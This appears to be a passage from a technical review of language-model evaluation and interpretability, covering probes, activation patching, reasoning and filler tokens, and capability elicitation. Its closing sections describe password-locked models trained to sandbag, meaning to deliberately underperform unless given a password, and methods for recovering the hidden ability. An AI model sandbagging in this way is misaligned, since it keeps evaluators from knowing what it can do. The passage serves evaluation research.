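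### Below chance without trying

A badly placed threshold can hold accuracy at 50% on a balanced test, but it can't push accuracy far below that if the ranking is good. Models do sometimes score well below chance, and there are several ordinary explanations for this, although evaluators may take it as a sign that a model is failing on purpose.

Villuri and colleagues got one such result by negating the question, so that the model had to answer YES if the conclusion did not follow. Qwen3-0.6B scored 38%. It answered NO 40 times, 32 of them for invalid conclusions, where YES was now correct. These figures imply a sample of 200 items, on which always answering YES would have given 100 correct answers. The model's 40 NOs made 32 of those wrong and eight others right, leaving 76 correct, or 38%. The model seems to have mostly ignored the negation, and most of its NOs would have been correct answers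 to the original question.

Strong models can fail in a similar way. When Hasan and colleagues asked questions of the form "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", Claude Opus 4.7 got 78% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79%. When they replaced "incorrect" with "not correct" and "invalid" with "not valid", the scores fell to 21% and 18%. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the listener to agree, so a model that replies "Yes" may mean that the statement is correct. If so, it has understood the logic, and its answer is marked wrong only because of how it interpreted the question.

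Arbitrary answer symbols caused an even larger reversal. Villuri and colleagues told models to answer B if the premises supported the conclusion and A if they didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked the invalid conclusion above the valid one in 97% of pairs. That is impossible without information about which conclusion is valid. The model had apparently swapped the letters' meanings. Shifting the threshold can't fix this, and accuracy stayed at about 50% after the correction, but reversing the sign of every margin would give an AUC of 0.97. This case doesn't fit any of the three categories, so a tester should look for margins with an AUC far below 0.5 as well as far above it.

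Below-chance scores can also appear and disappear during ordinary training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked how small Pythia models completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Partway through training, a model with 160 million parameters favored the right name only 31.7% of the time, when chance was 50%. It gave the repeated name about twice the probability of the other one, apparently because it had learned to repeat names but not yet when to avoid repeating them. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving throughout this period, and it later became almost perfect at the task.

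Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses such reversals to argue that a misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation. He relies on signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that separates a judge's sensitivity from its criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity as the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of item, measured in units of its spread, and the criterion as the position of the threshold. If a model's margins rank the items backwards, its sensitivity is negative, and a misplaced threshold can't explain that because moving the threshold changes only the criterion.

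Laubrock found clear examples among statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes on the pretrained version of Apertus 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the model's own margins did worse than chance, with a sensitivity of −0.88 (an AUC of about 0.27). After the developers trained the model on example dialogues, its margins separated the statements as well as the probes did. In the pretrained version, a probe trained only on statements without "not" also ranked the negated ones backwards, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did. The model may therefore have ignored the "not", although Laubrock did not check this statement by statement.

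Laubrock also asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and several ranked the texts backwards. These models may have applied one fixed idea of what AI writing looks like, which would put them above chance on some texts and below it on others, rather than inverting a correct internal answer. A probe that he trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages backwards too, because features that mark AI writing in one kind of text mark human writing in another. Simple counts of words and word pairs separated the texts as well as the probes did, so in this task the probes gave no evidence of information beyond the surface features of the text.

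### When the text gives the answer away

Villuri and colleagues restricted the model to one word because they had found a problem when they let models write the conclusion themselves. Probes on the models' activations seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. The researchers then trained a classifier on ten features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete.

| How they marked the 4B model's answers | Ten text features | Probe on activations |
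|---|---|---|
| Strictly | AUC 0.947 | AUC 0.818 |
| Leniently | AUC 0.970 | AUC 0.837 |

Adding the activations to the text features gave no improvement. Most wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a classifier needed no logic to recognise them.

The marking method can make this worse. The researchers first counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference, and 15.7% of answers passed. When two language models judged the answers strictly, only 5.5% passed. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and format, so a probe that detects these will appear to detect correctness. Testing the probe on new kinds of proof doesn't reveal the mistake, because the same marking rule applies there.

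*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length alone often works as well as much more elaborate methods for detecting false statements, because false responses tend to be longer. Features of the question can also aid prediction. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of whether an answer would be right by at most about three percentage points over predictions based on the prompt alone. They helped more, by 7.4 points, in predicting whether the model would decline to answer or make something up. That makes sense, since declining is the model's own behavior, whereas the correctness of an answer also depends on the world. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations added about 0.05 to the AUC over a baseline that included facts about the question, such as the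 length of the proof.

Surface features don't explain every probe's accuracy, however. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested whether a probe could tell when a response went beyond its source documents. Response length alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.664, but comparing each response only with others of similar length lowered the probe's AUC slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes another control, in which a linear fit predicts each activation from prompt length and the probe is trained on what remains after subtracting that prediction. Both methods control only for features that someone has thought to measure.

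### How much hidden knowledge is left?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge was already in the output logits. This fairly describes Qwen3-0.6B on their logic items. It also applies to any study that compares a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the model's answers, because that comparison doesn't separate ranking from threshold.

A constant bias does not so easily explain the gap found by Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked answers 40% better on average than the best output-based score. That score was the probability that the model would call an answer correct, which rises with the margin between "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose the margins for three answers to one question are 4, 3 and 1. If the model has a constant bias of 3 towards "correct", removing it gives 1, 0 and −2, which leaves the order unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues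 measured only the order, so a constant bias would not affect their result. Their gap corresponds to the small difference between 0.887 and 0.964 in the logic experiment, not to the large one between 50% accuracy and 0.964.

A bias could still have had a small effect through rounding, which may explain the tie at 0.980 in the Volvo B58 example. Models often compute with 16-bit numbers, and in one common format the values just below 1 are 1/256 apart. The three highest scores in that example, 0.980, 0.941 and 0.926, all fit this spacing. If rounding caused the tie, a strong bias towards "correct" had pushed the scores into a range where rounding removes small differences. Comparing the unrounded margins would show whether rounding caused the tie.

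The answer symbols are a more serious worry. Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to reply A for correct and B for incorrect, and arbitrary letters reversed the 4B model's rankings in the logic experiment. Their models did not fail that badly, since the score based on these letters was the best of the output-based scores. But a weaker effect of the same kind could have lowered that score and made the probe look better by comparison. Repeating the test with "Yes" and "No", or with the letters swapped, would show how much of the gap between the probe and this score remains.

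The probe may instead be relying on surface cues in the answers. It might have learned to prefer neatly written names, as the previous section suggested, or names of a certain length. The study has no baseline that uses only the answer's text, but a classifier trained on such features alone, with the same 2,000 questions, could rank the same answers. If it ranked them nearly as well as the probe, most of the apparent hidden knowledge would be about spelling and format. Surface cues seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since most wrong answers are also ordinary names of people or companies, but finding out how much they explain would require this comparison.

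Results on multiple-choice tests suggest that the gap depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained probes to predict the correct option from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On the science and social science parts of MMLU, the probes were at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the probes were about 20 points more accurate.

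Some of the larger gaps may again come from a misplaced threshold. Park and colleagues also used BBQ, a test of stereotypes in which the right answer to about half of the questions is "undetermined" because the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that answer only 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe trained on the answer key has an advantage over a model that has never seen it, because the probe can learn how often this option is right. A useful follow-up would be to correct the model's answers so that it chooses "undetermined" half the time, then measure its accuracy and how far the probe is still ahead.

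Our biology test is much closer to MMLU than to TruthfulQA, so if a model scored 31%, a probe would probably not find much more knowledge than the score reflects. But a tester should check the logits first, because correcting for a preference for one letter may recover most of the model's knowledge.

It is uncertain how far the logic experiment generalises. Villuri and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, on artificial English tasks with exact answers. The gap shrank with size in one family of models on one task, but that task was easy for the larger models, so the gap might be wider on questions that are hard for them. The researchers also never altered the activations, so they could not establish whether the model uses the information that the probe found at layer 18 to put the margins in the right order or ranks the conclusions some other way. The last step, from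 margin to answer, needs no such intervention, because the margin's sign determines the choice between YES and NO by definition.

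## Changing internal states to see whether the model uses them

Suppose a probe finds "John Lennon" in a model's activations while the model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model may use its representation of Lennon to get to Yoko Ono, or it may link the song directly to Ono and represent Lennon only because texts about "Imagine" usually mention him. The probe could be equally accurate in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes as it should if the model uses the representation of Lennon.

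### Swapping one singer for another

The most direct method is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. For the question about "Imagine", it could work like this:

1. Give the model "The spouse of the performer of Space Oddity is" and save its activations for the last token of the song's title at, say, layer 10. The performer is David Bowie, so the right answer is Iman.
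2. Give the model the question about "Imagine" and check that it answers "Yoko Ono".
3. Run the "Imagine" question again, but at layer 10 replace the activations for the last token of the title with the saved ones. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with the old one.

If the model now answers "Iman", the saved activations contain something that determines the answer. If it still answers "Yoko Ono", the later layers either didn't depend on the activations that were replaced or got the same information from elsewhere. If it answers with nonsense, the patch probably just disrupted the computation.

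A patch can also move the model toward the new answer without changing its output. Researchers can measure this using the margin between the two answers, m = z_Iman − z_Ono:

effect = (m_patched − m_original) / (m_donor − m_original)

Suppose the margin is −6 on the "Imagine" question and 5 on the "Space Oddity" question, and the patch raises it from −6 to 2.8. The effect is 8.8/11 = 0.8, or 80% of the difference between the two original margins.

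Even a complete switch to "Iman" wouldn't prove that the model used Bowie as a bridge, because the saved activations also represent the song, and the model may link "Space Oddity" directly to Iman. A stricter test would take the activations from a question that identifies Bowie without mentioning the song, such as one about the actor who played the goblin king in *Labyrinth*, or alter only the part of the activations that represents the singer.

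In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) altered specific parts of a model's internal state in this way. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". First they trained a more readable network to approximate Claude's computation using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept such as Texas. Then they traced how the features affected each other. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make the answer "Austin" more likely.

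The tracing only describes the approximation, so the researchers also intervened on Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found by asking the same question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A model that relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin would not have switched to the capital of California, so this is good evidence that Claude used a representation of the state to choose the capital. But the researchers also found a shortcut, so the answer "Austin" did not depend on the two steps alone.

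### Removing information

Ablation removes information from the activations to see whether the model can do without it. If a linear probe reads some property along a direction **w** of length 1, researchers can remove that direction from the activations **h**:

**h**′ = **h** − (**w**·**h**)**w**

For example, if **w** = (0.6, 0.8) and **h** = (3, 1), then **w**·**h** = 2.6 and **h**′ = (1.44, −1.08). The probe now gets **w**·**h**′ = 0, as it would for any original **h**. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers can train a new probe and repeat the process until no linear probe beats chance. They then run the rest of the model and measure its accuracy on its main task.

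Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this kind of removal to test which properties language models use. If accuracy falls after a property is removed, the model was presumably relying on it. This inference requires the removal to leave everything else intact. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, point out that the widely used method of repeated removal also makes random changes to the activations. They found that mean projection and LEACE remove information more selectively. A useful control is to remove the same number of random directions and see whether accuracy falls just as far.

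The kind of error a model makes after an ablation can be more informative than the size of the drop in accuracy. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favor naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. General damage would be unlikely to produce such specific errors.

The researchers got a similar result with a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a condition the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder instead.

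### Bridge entities that come too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed questions it could still answer when part of the wording was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". To read the activations, they used Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a separate prompt and uses the model's output as a description of what the activation represents.

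In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the song's title around layer 8, on average, when the model answered correctly. The final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 17. The researchers also blocked attention from the end of the question to the title, seven layers at a time, to see whether the answer changed. They reported information passing between the two positions in 71–97% of cases, but they counted a case if either this intervention or one of two reading methods gave a positive result. The range therefore doesn't measure how often blocking attention changed the answer.

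The order of the two steps fits the idea that models sometimes fail because they find the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this by "back-patching", which means copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one and running the model from there, so that it can use its earlier layers again. For 32–66% of the questions that a model had got wrong despite knowing both facts, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

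However, Biran and colleagues picked the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the answers. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some successes may be luck, as can happen when a tester tries many prompts and reports only the best. A fairer test would choose the layers on one set of questions and apply them to another. It would also count how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer, such as the wife of a different singer.

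### When the answer appears before the bridge

If models work through a question one hop at a time, each bridge entity should become readable before the answer that depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. It included only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it knew each individual fact.

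The table shows the average layer at which each item first became readable in Llama 3. The researchers looked for the first bridge entity at the question's subject and for the final answer at its last token.

| Number of hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With four hops, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. With three, it appeared after the first bridge entity but before the second, which became readable around layer 7. GPT-J showed a similar pattern with three hops, but its four-hop averages, which come from only 42 questions, did not. Neither model showed the answer appearing before a bridge entity with two hops, so these results don't contradict those of Biran and colleagues, but they make it harder to argue that models answer longer questions through a series of lookups in successive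 layers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, including likely final answers, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the right one. Some of this early recall could be informed guessing. If a question ends by asking for a country's capital, a model can recall likely capitals before it has identified the country.

They also tested whether the early recall affects the model's answer. They added noise to the subject of a question, saved the resulting activations at other tokens, and copied them into a run without noise. A larger drop in the probability of the right answer meant that the model relied more on information it had already computed from the subject at those tokens. In GPT-J, altering early layers near the end of the question had a larger effect than altering activations at the subject. In Llama 3, the more capable model,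 altering those layers had a much smaller effect. So an answer that is readable early may strongly influence one model's output and hardly affect another's.

### What models compute over filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after the question, can make a model more accurate. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) investigated what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do at those positions. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

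The researchers read the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest at that layer. When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared over the early dots and the second over later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so in those cases DeepSeek had retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

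To show that the model used this content, Brauer and colleagues made 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored states at the filler tokens from one question's run (the donor) into the other's. This raised the donor question's answer from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. Similar copying on systems of equations changed 35% of answers, but only 6% of answers became the donor's. These rates may be low because the model could still read the original question directly.

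In a further experiment on sums of two facts, transplanting all the filler positions raised the donor's answer by 70 ranks. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable raised it by 65, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12. The model therefore probably used the numbers that the logit lens detected.

The researchers also built a decoder that needs no training or answer key. It collects the 50 most prominent tokens from the filler positions and asks another language model what the first model was working out. The decoder recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of correctly answered questions. Some of that success came from context. Even when the researchers replaced the two atomic numbers in the list with random ones, the second model recovered both true numbers 39% of the time for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi, presumably with help from element names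 there. All the tasks had intermediate values that a person could name, so the method might miss computations without such values.

### Retrieval and reasoning in the same answer

The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is a clear example of retrieval and reasoning working together. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other retrieves the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

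The model had memorised single-digit sums, but it had not simply memorised this answer. The same lookup feature was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number and the journal's starting date together give 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

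When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, as children learn at school. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes the method Claude actually used as a "latent shortcut" that its explanation left out. The explanation was incomplete, but "shortcut" is misleading if it suggests that Claude wasn't really adding. Levesque's pamphlet for adding numbers also contains a table of single-digit sums, and the person who follows it still has to combine the entries.

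*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) places tasks on a continuum according to how much a model must transform the information it recalls, and argues that most tasks need both retrieval and reasoning. This fits the two-hop questions, where the model retrieves a fact at each hop and reasons by using the first fact to choose what to retrieve next. It also fits the Dallas question, where the two-step path and the shortcut both contributed to the answer.

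There is still a good argument for keeping the distinction. A model that has only memorised "Dallas" with "Austin" should fail on new combinations of city and state, and swapping its representation of Texas should not change its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that researchers can observe this difference inside models. In work by Yang and colleagues, models built a representation of the bridge entity when they combined two facts, but bypassed it on questions that invited shortcuts. DeepSeek's failed sums also show that a model can retrieve the facts it needs without combining them.

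It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular step is retrieval or reasoning, and how much each path contributes to an answer, than to apply a single label to the whole answer, let alone to the model.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B's activations that perfectly separated mathematics problems from factual questions, with an AUC of 1.00. But a classifier using only the words of the prompts had an AUC of 0.99, so the direction may just reflect the topic. The direction also changed substantially after reinforcement learning, although a new probe could still separate the prompts perfectly. Nabi did not alter the activations and does not claim that the direction controls how the model answers.

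### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also be extremely accurate without the internal structure people expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

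F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the model on a small share of the true forces and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. When they used a program to search for formulas that matched its predictions on five sets of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and didn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

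Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks rather than one general law. They found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model seemed to retain only the information about the board that it needed for its original task, predicting the next move.

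These experiments test how a model adapts to a new task and don't look at its internal states directly. As with the invented facts, fine-tuning could fail to draw on something the model represents. Using force as the target is also a problem. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because it cancels out of the acceleration. The model saw only positions, so it may have had no good way to estimate the masses that the comparison model received. If its predictions were mostly noise, a program searching for formulas could return a different one for each sample even if the model did not contain five laws.

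The researchers may have made the task harder still by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own token. The model then had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its token representations with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate accurate distances or forces.

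They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some added noise so that small errors would not build up. A model given 100 past positions represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles Kepler's approach, which describes orbits as ellipses without explaining them. A model given only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The model given 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions.

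So the original model may have lacked Newton's law partly because its task didn't require it. However, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used only linear probes, which can't establish that either model used what the probes found. In the two-position model, the force might be readable for a trivial reason. Over a short time step Δt, the acceleration is approximately

**a** ≈ (**r**_next − 2**r**_now + **r**_previous)/Δt²

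The acceleration of an orbiting body can be estimated as a weighted sum of the two positions given to the model and the one it predicts. Force is proportional to acceleration, so a linear probe could recover the force from any accurate model that represents all three positions, whether or not the model calculates forces to make its prediction. A better test of whether it does would be to patch in the force from another orbit while leaving the represented positions unchanged.

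### What interventions leave open

A model may have backup pathways. If researchers remove its representation of Texas and it still answers "Austin", it may normally use that representation but fall back on a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers removed their knowledge of the first fact. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the information. Removing the suspected backup too would give stronger evidence.

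Interventions can also create internal states that never occur in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values. When they replaced the Texas features with features for places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. A strong enough intervention might produce the expected answer through a computation that the model doesn't normally use. The evidence is more convincing if activations copied from a real run change the answer at their normal strength. Even then, the state is a mixture, because the prompt still mentions Dallas while the copied activations represent California.

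Successful experiments on a few prompts may not generalise either. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples "existence proofs" from a biased sample. Results on the same task can also differ between models. For example, filler tokens helped DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with sums of remembered facts but did not help Qwen 3 480B. Outside researchers usually can't run these experiments on closed models because they can't access the activations.

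To show that the model's right answers on the biology test came from a representation of how cells release energy, a tester would need to intervene on many questions. Many of the model's 155 right answers may be lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance could change. The tester should therefore start with energy questions that the model consistently gets right, and compare the effect of altering the supposed representation with the effect of equally large changes in random directions. If the claim is right, altering the representation should have little effect on answers about other topics, such as genetics.

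## Drawing out more than a first test shows

Our biology model got 345 of its 500 questions wrong, but it might have answered some correctly if the tester had asked differently. If luck, shortcuts and contamination don't explain a high score, the score shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, while a low score shows only that this attempt did not bring out the ability.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well to typical examples of the task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translation, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't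 include a French–English dictionary. A tester can therefore prove that a model possesses an ability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to prove that it doesn't.

Elicitation is evaluators' term for trying to bring out a model's full ability. As with the invented facts, a failed attempt is strong evidence of absence only if the same attempt rarely fails on models that have the ability. If it fails on only 5% of them, and always fails on models without the ability, a failure lowers the chance that this model has it from 50% to about 5%. Trying ten more prompts may not help much, because whatever made the first one fail may make the others fail too.

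*Structured but Silent* (2026) found that probes on four models' activations could identify what a user's request required better than the models could state it. The paper cautiously attributes this gap to its particular prompt and scoring, not to a limit on what the models could ever express.

A score can also rise during elicitation for reasons other than existing knowledge:

| Method | What can raise the score | What to compare it with |
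|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | A clearer task, or help contained in the prompt | The same prompt given to a model without the ability |
| Written reasoning | More computation, or related facts the model recalls | Meaningless text of the same length |
| Many samples | Right answers the model rarely gives, or lucky guesses | The same number of blind guesses |
| Fine-tuning | Easier access to existing knowledge, or new knowledge and shortcuts | The same training given to a model without the ability |

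### Better prompts and more attempts

A better prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so unless the prompt supplies the missing information, any improvement comes from something the model could already do. Sometimes the prompt only corrects a bias, as when four worked examples stopped Qwen3-0.6B from answering YES to everything. Greenblatt and colleagues also cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who used such a prompt would underestimate those models.

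Another approach is to sample many answers and count a question as solved if any of them is right. Researchers call the resulting score pass@k, where k is the number of samples. It is a poor measure for multiple-choice tests, because a uniform guesser with four options has an expected score of

pass@k = 1 − (3/4)^k

which is 94.4% for ten samples. On our biology test, the guesser would "solve" about 472 of the 500 questions. A model that knows 8% of the answers and guesses afresh on the rest would solve about 474. On a single attempt these two differ by six percentage points, so counting any success hides most of the evidence that the second one knows something. Taking each model's most common answer avoids this problem, since a uniform guesser's most common answer is still right only 25% of the time.

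Open-ended questions make lucky guesses less likely but don't rule them out. If a question asks for a year and 50 years are equally plausible, 100 independent guesses will include the right one 87% of the time. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the samples. This may be easy when the answer is a computer program, because they can run it. When the answer is a historical date, the marker supplies knowledge that the model may not have.

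### Why reasoning helps models recall simple facts

Written reasoning clearly helps with long calculations, but it is less obvious why it should help a model recall a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, and so the same stored knowledge. The researchers took 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

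Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gap often widened as the number of samples grew, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified the score nearly doubled at some values of k. This suggests that reasoning did more than make likely answers likelier, since those answers would have come up anyway with enough samples, and the gap would have narrowed. Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions needed only one fact, and the others showed no larger benefit, although there were too few for a precise comparison.

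The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, to separate the effect of extra computation from that of the reasoning's content. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so the meaningless text produced most of the single-attempt gain.

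Part of that gain might have come just from switching the model into reasoning mode, which it may have practised more in training. To check, the researchers also tried writing "Let me think." only once. Repeating it worked better, and since the two versions differ only in length, this is good evidence that the extra computation helps. But on SimpleQA-Verified, performance declined when the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

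Filler never fully matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too. To test this, the researchers used another model to list the facts in each piece of reasoning, leaving out any statement that directly gave the answer. With reasoning switched off, Gemini did better when shown this list than when shown meaningless text of similar length. For example, it named the wrong tenth king of Nepal at first, but answered correctly after reading the facts it had recalled about the earlier kings.

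This control isn't perfect, because the filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question. The right name could still appear elsewhere in the list, and Gemini might have just picked it out. Removing every fact that mentions the answer would test this. But Gemini produced the facts itself without a search engine, so even a name picked from the list would have come from its own knowledge.

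Reasoning might also raise pass@100 without improving recall, by making a model's guesses more varied. This could inflate the results for questions with few plausible answers, such as those about years. But variety doesn't explain the gains on a single attempt, and the researchers chose the EntityQuestions topics partly because they have many possible answers. The best interpretation is that written reasoning gives the model more computation and more useful context, which together bring out facts it had already stored.

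### Models locked with a password

To measure how often elicitation fails, researchers need models that have an ability but don't show it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made some by fine-tuning models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Their usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which doesn't help solve the problem, so a model that does well with it must have the ability.

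The researchers then tried to restore this performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. MMLU, the multiple-choice test, required a few hundred examples. This may be because a whole solution contains much more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

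Fine-tuning could also fall short. Locked models trained on example solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, surpassed it but did not regain their full ability, however many examples they received. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, worked well when the locked model sometimes answered correctly, but a model imitating a very weak mathematician gave too few correct answers to reward.

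*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods for bringing out hidden abilities in locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could do this in that study, but adding a fixed vector to the activations could not. For programming, only fine-tuning worked. ("Sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming.)

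Le and colleagues showed that editing activations can work after all if the edit sets them to the right value:

**h**′ = **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v** + t**v**

This formula adds one term to the formula for ablation. The vector **v** is the direction that distinguishes the model's locked activations from its unlocked ones, and t is the average unlocked value along that direction. In one small model, the locked value was −28 and the unlocked value was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Plain ablation sets the value to 0, below this threshold, and recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy.

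In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, setting the value along a chosen direction at a few layers recovered 94–101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Editing a random direction had no such effect. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't be supplying the answers.

The method recovered only 44% of the lost accuracy in a locked Gemma model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, and it failed on a model with a defence called circuit breaking, which redirects the activations each time the model runs. It also needs examples of the model performing honestly, which a tester may not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method.

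### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

Researchers can measure how much ability there is to recover in a locked model by giving it the password. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used this to test fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration. The fine-tuning restored full performance in every locked model, but it also raised the scores of some models that had no lock, by about 10 percentage points in two cases.

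One locked model gained about 36 points on a set of hacking challenges, but the password raised its score by only 13. The other 23 points may have come from skills the demonstration taught or from abilities the password didn't bring out. The researchers also kept the version of each model that improved most on the test, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

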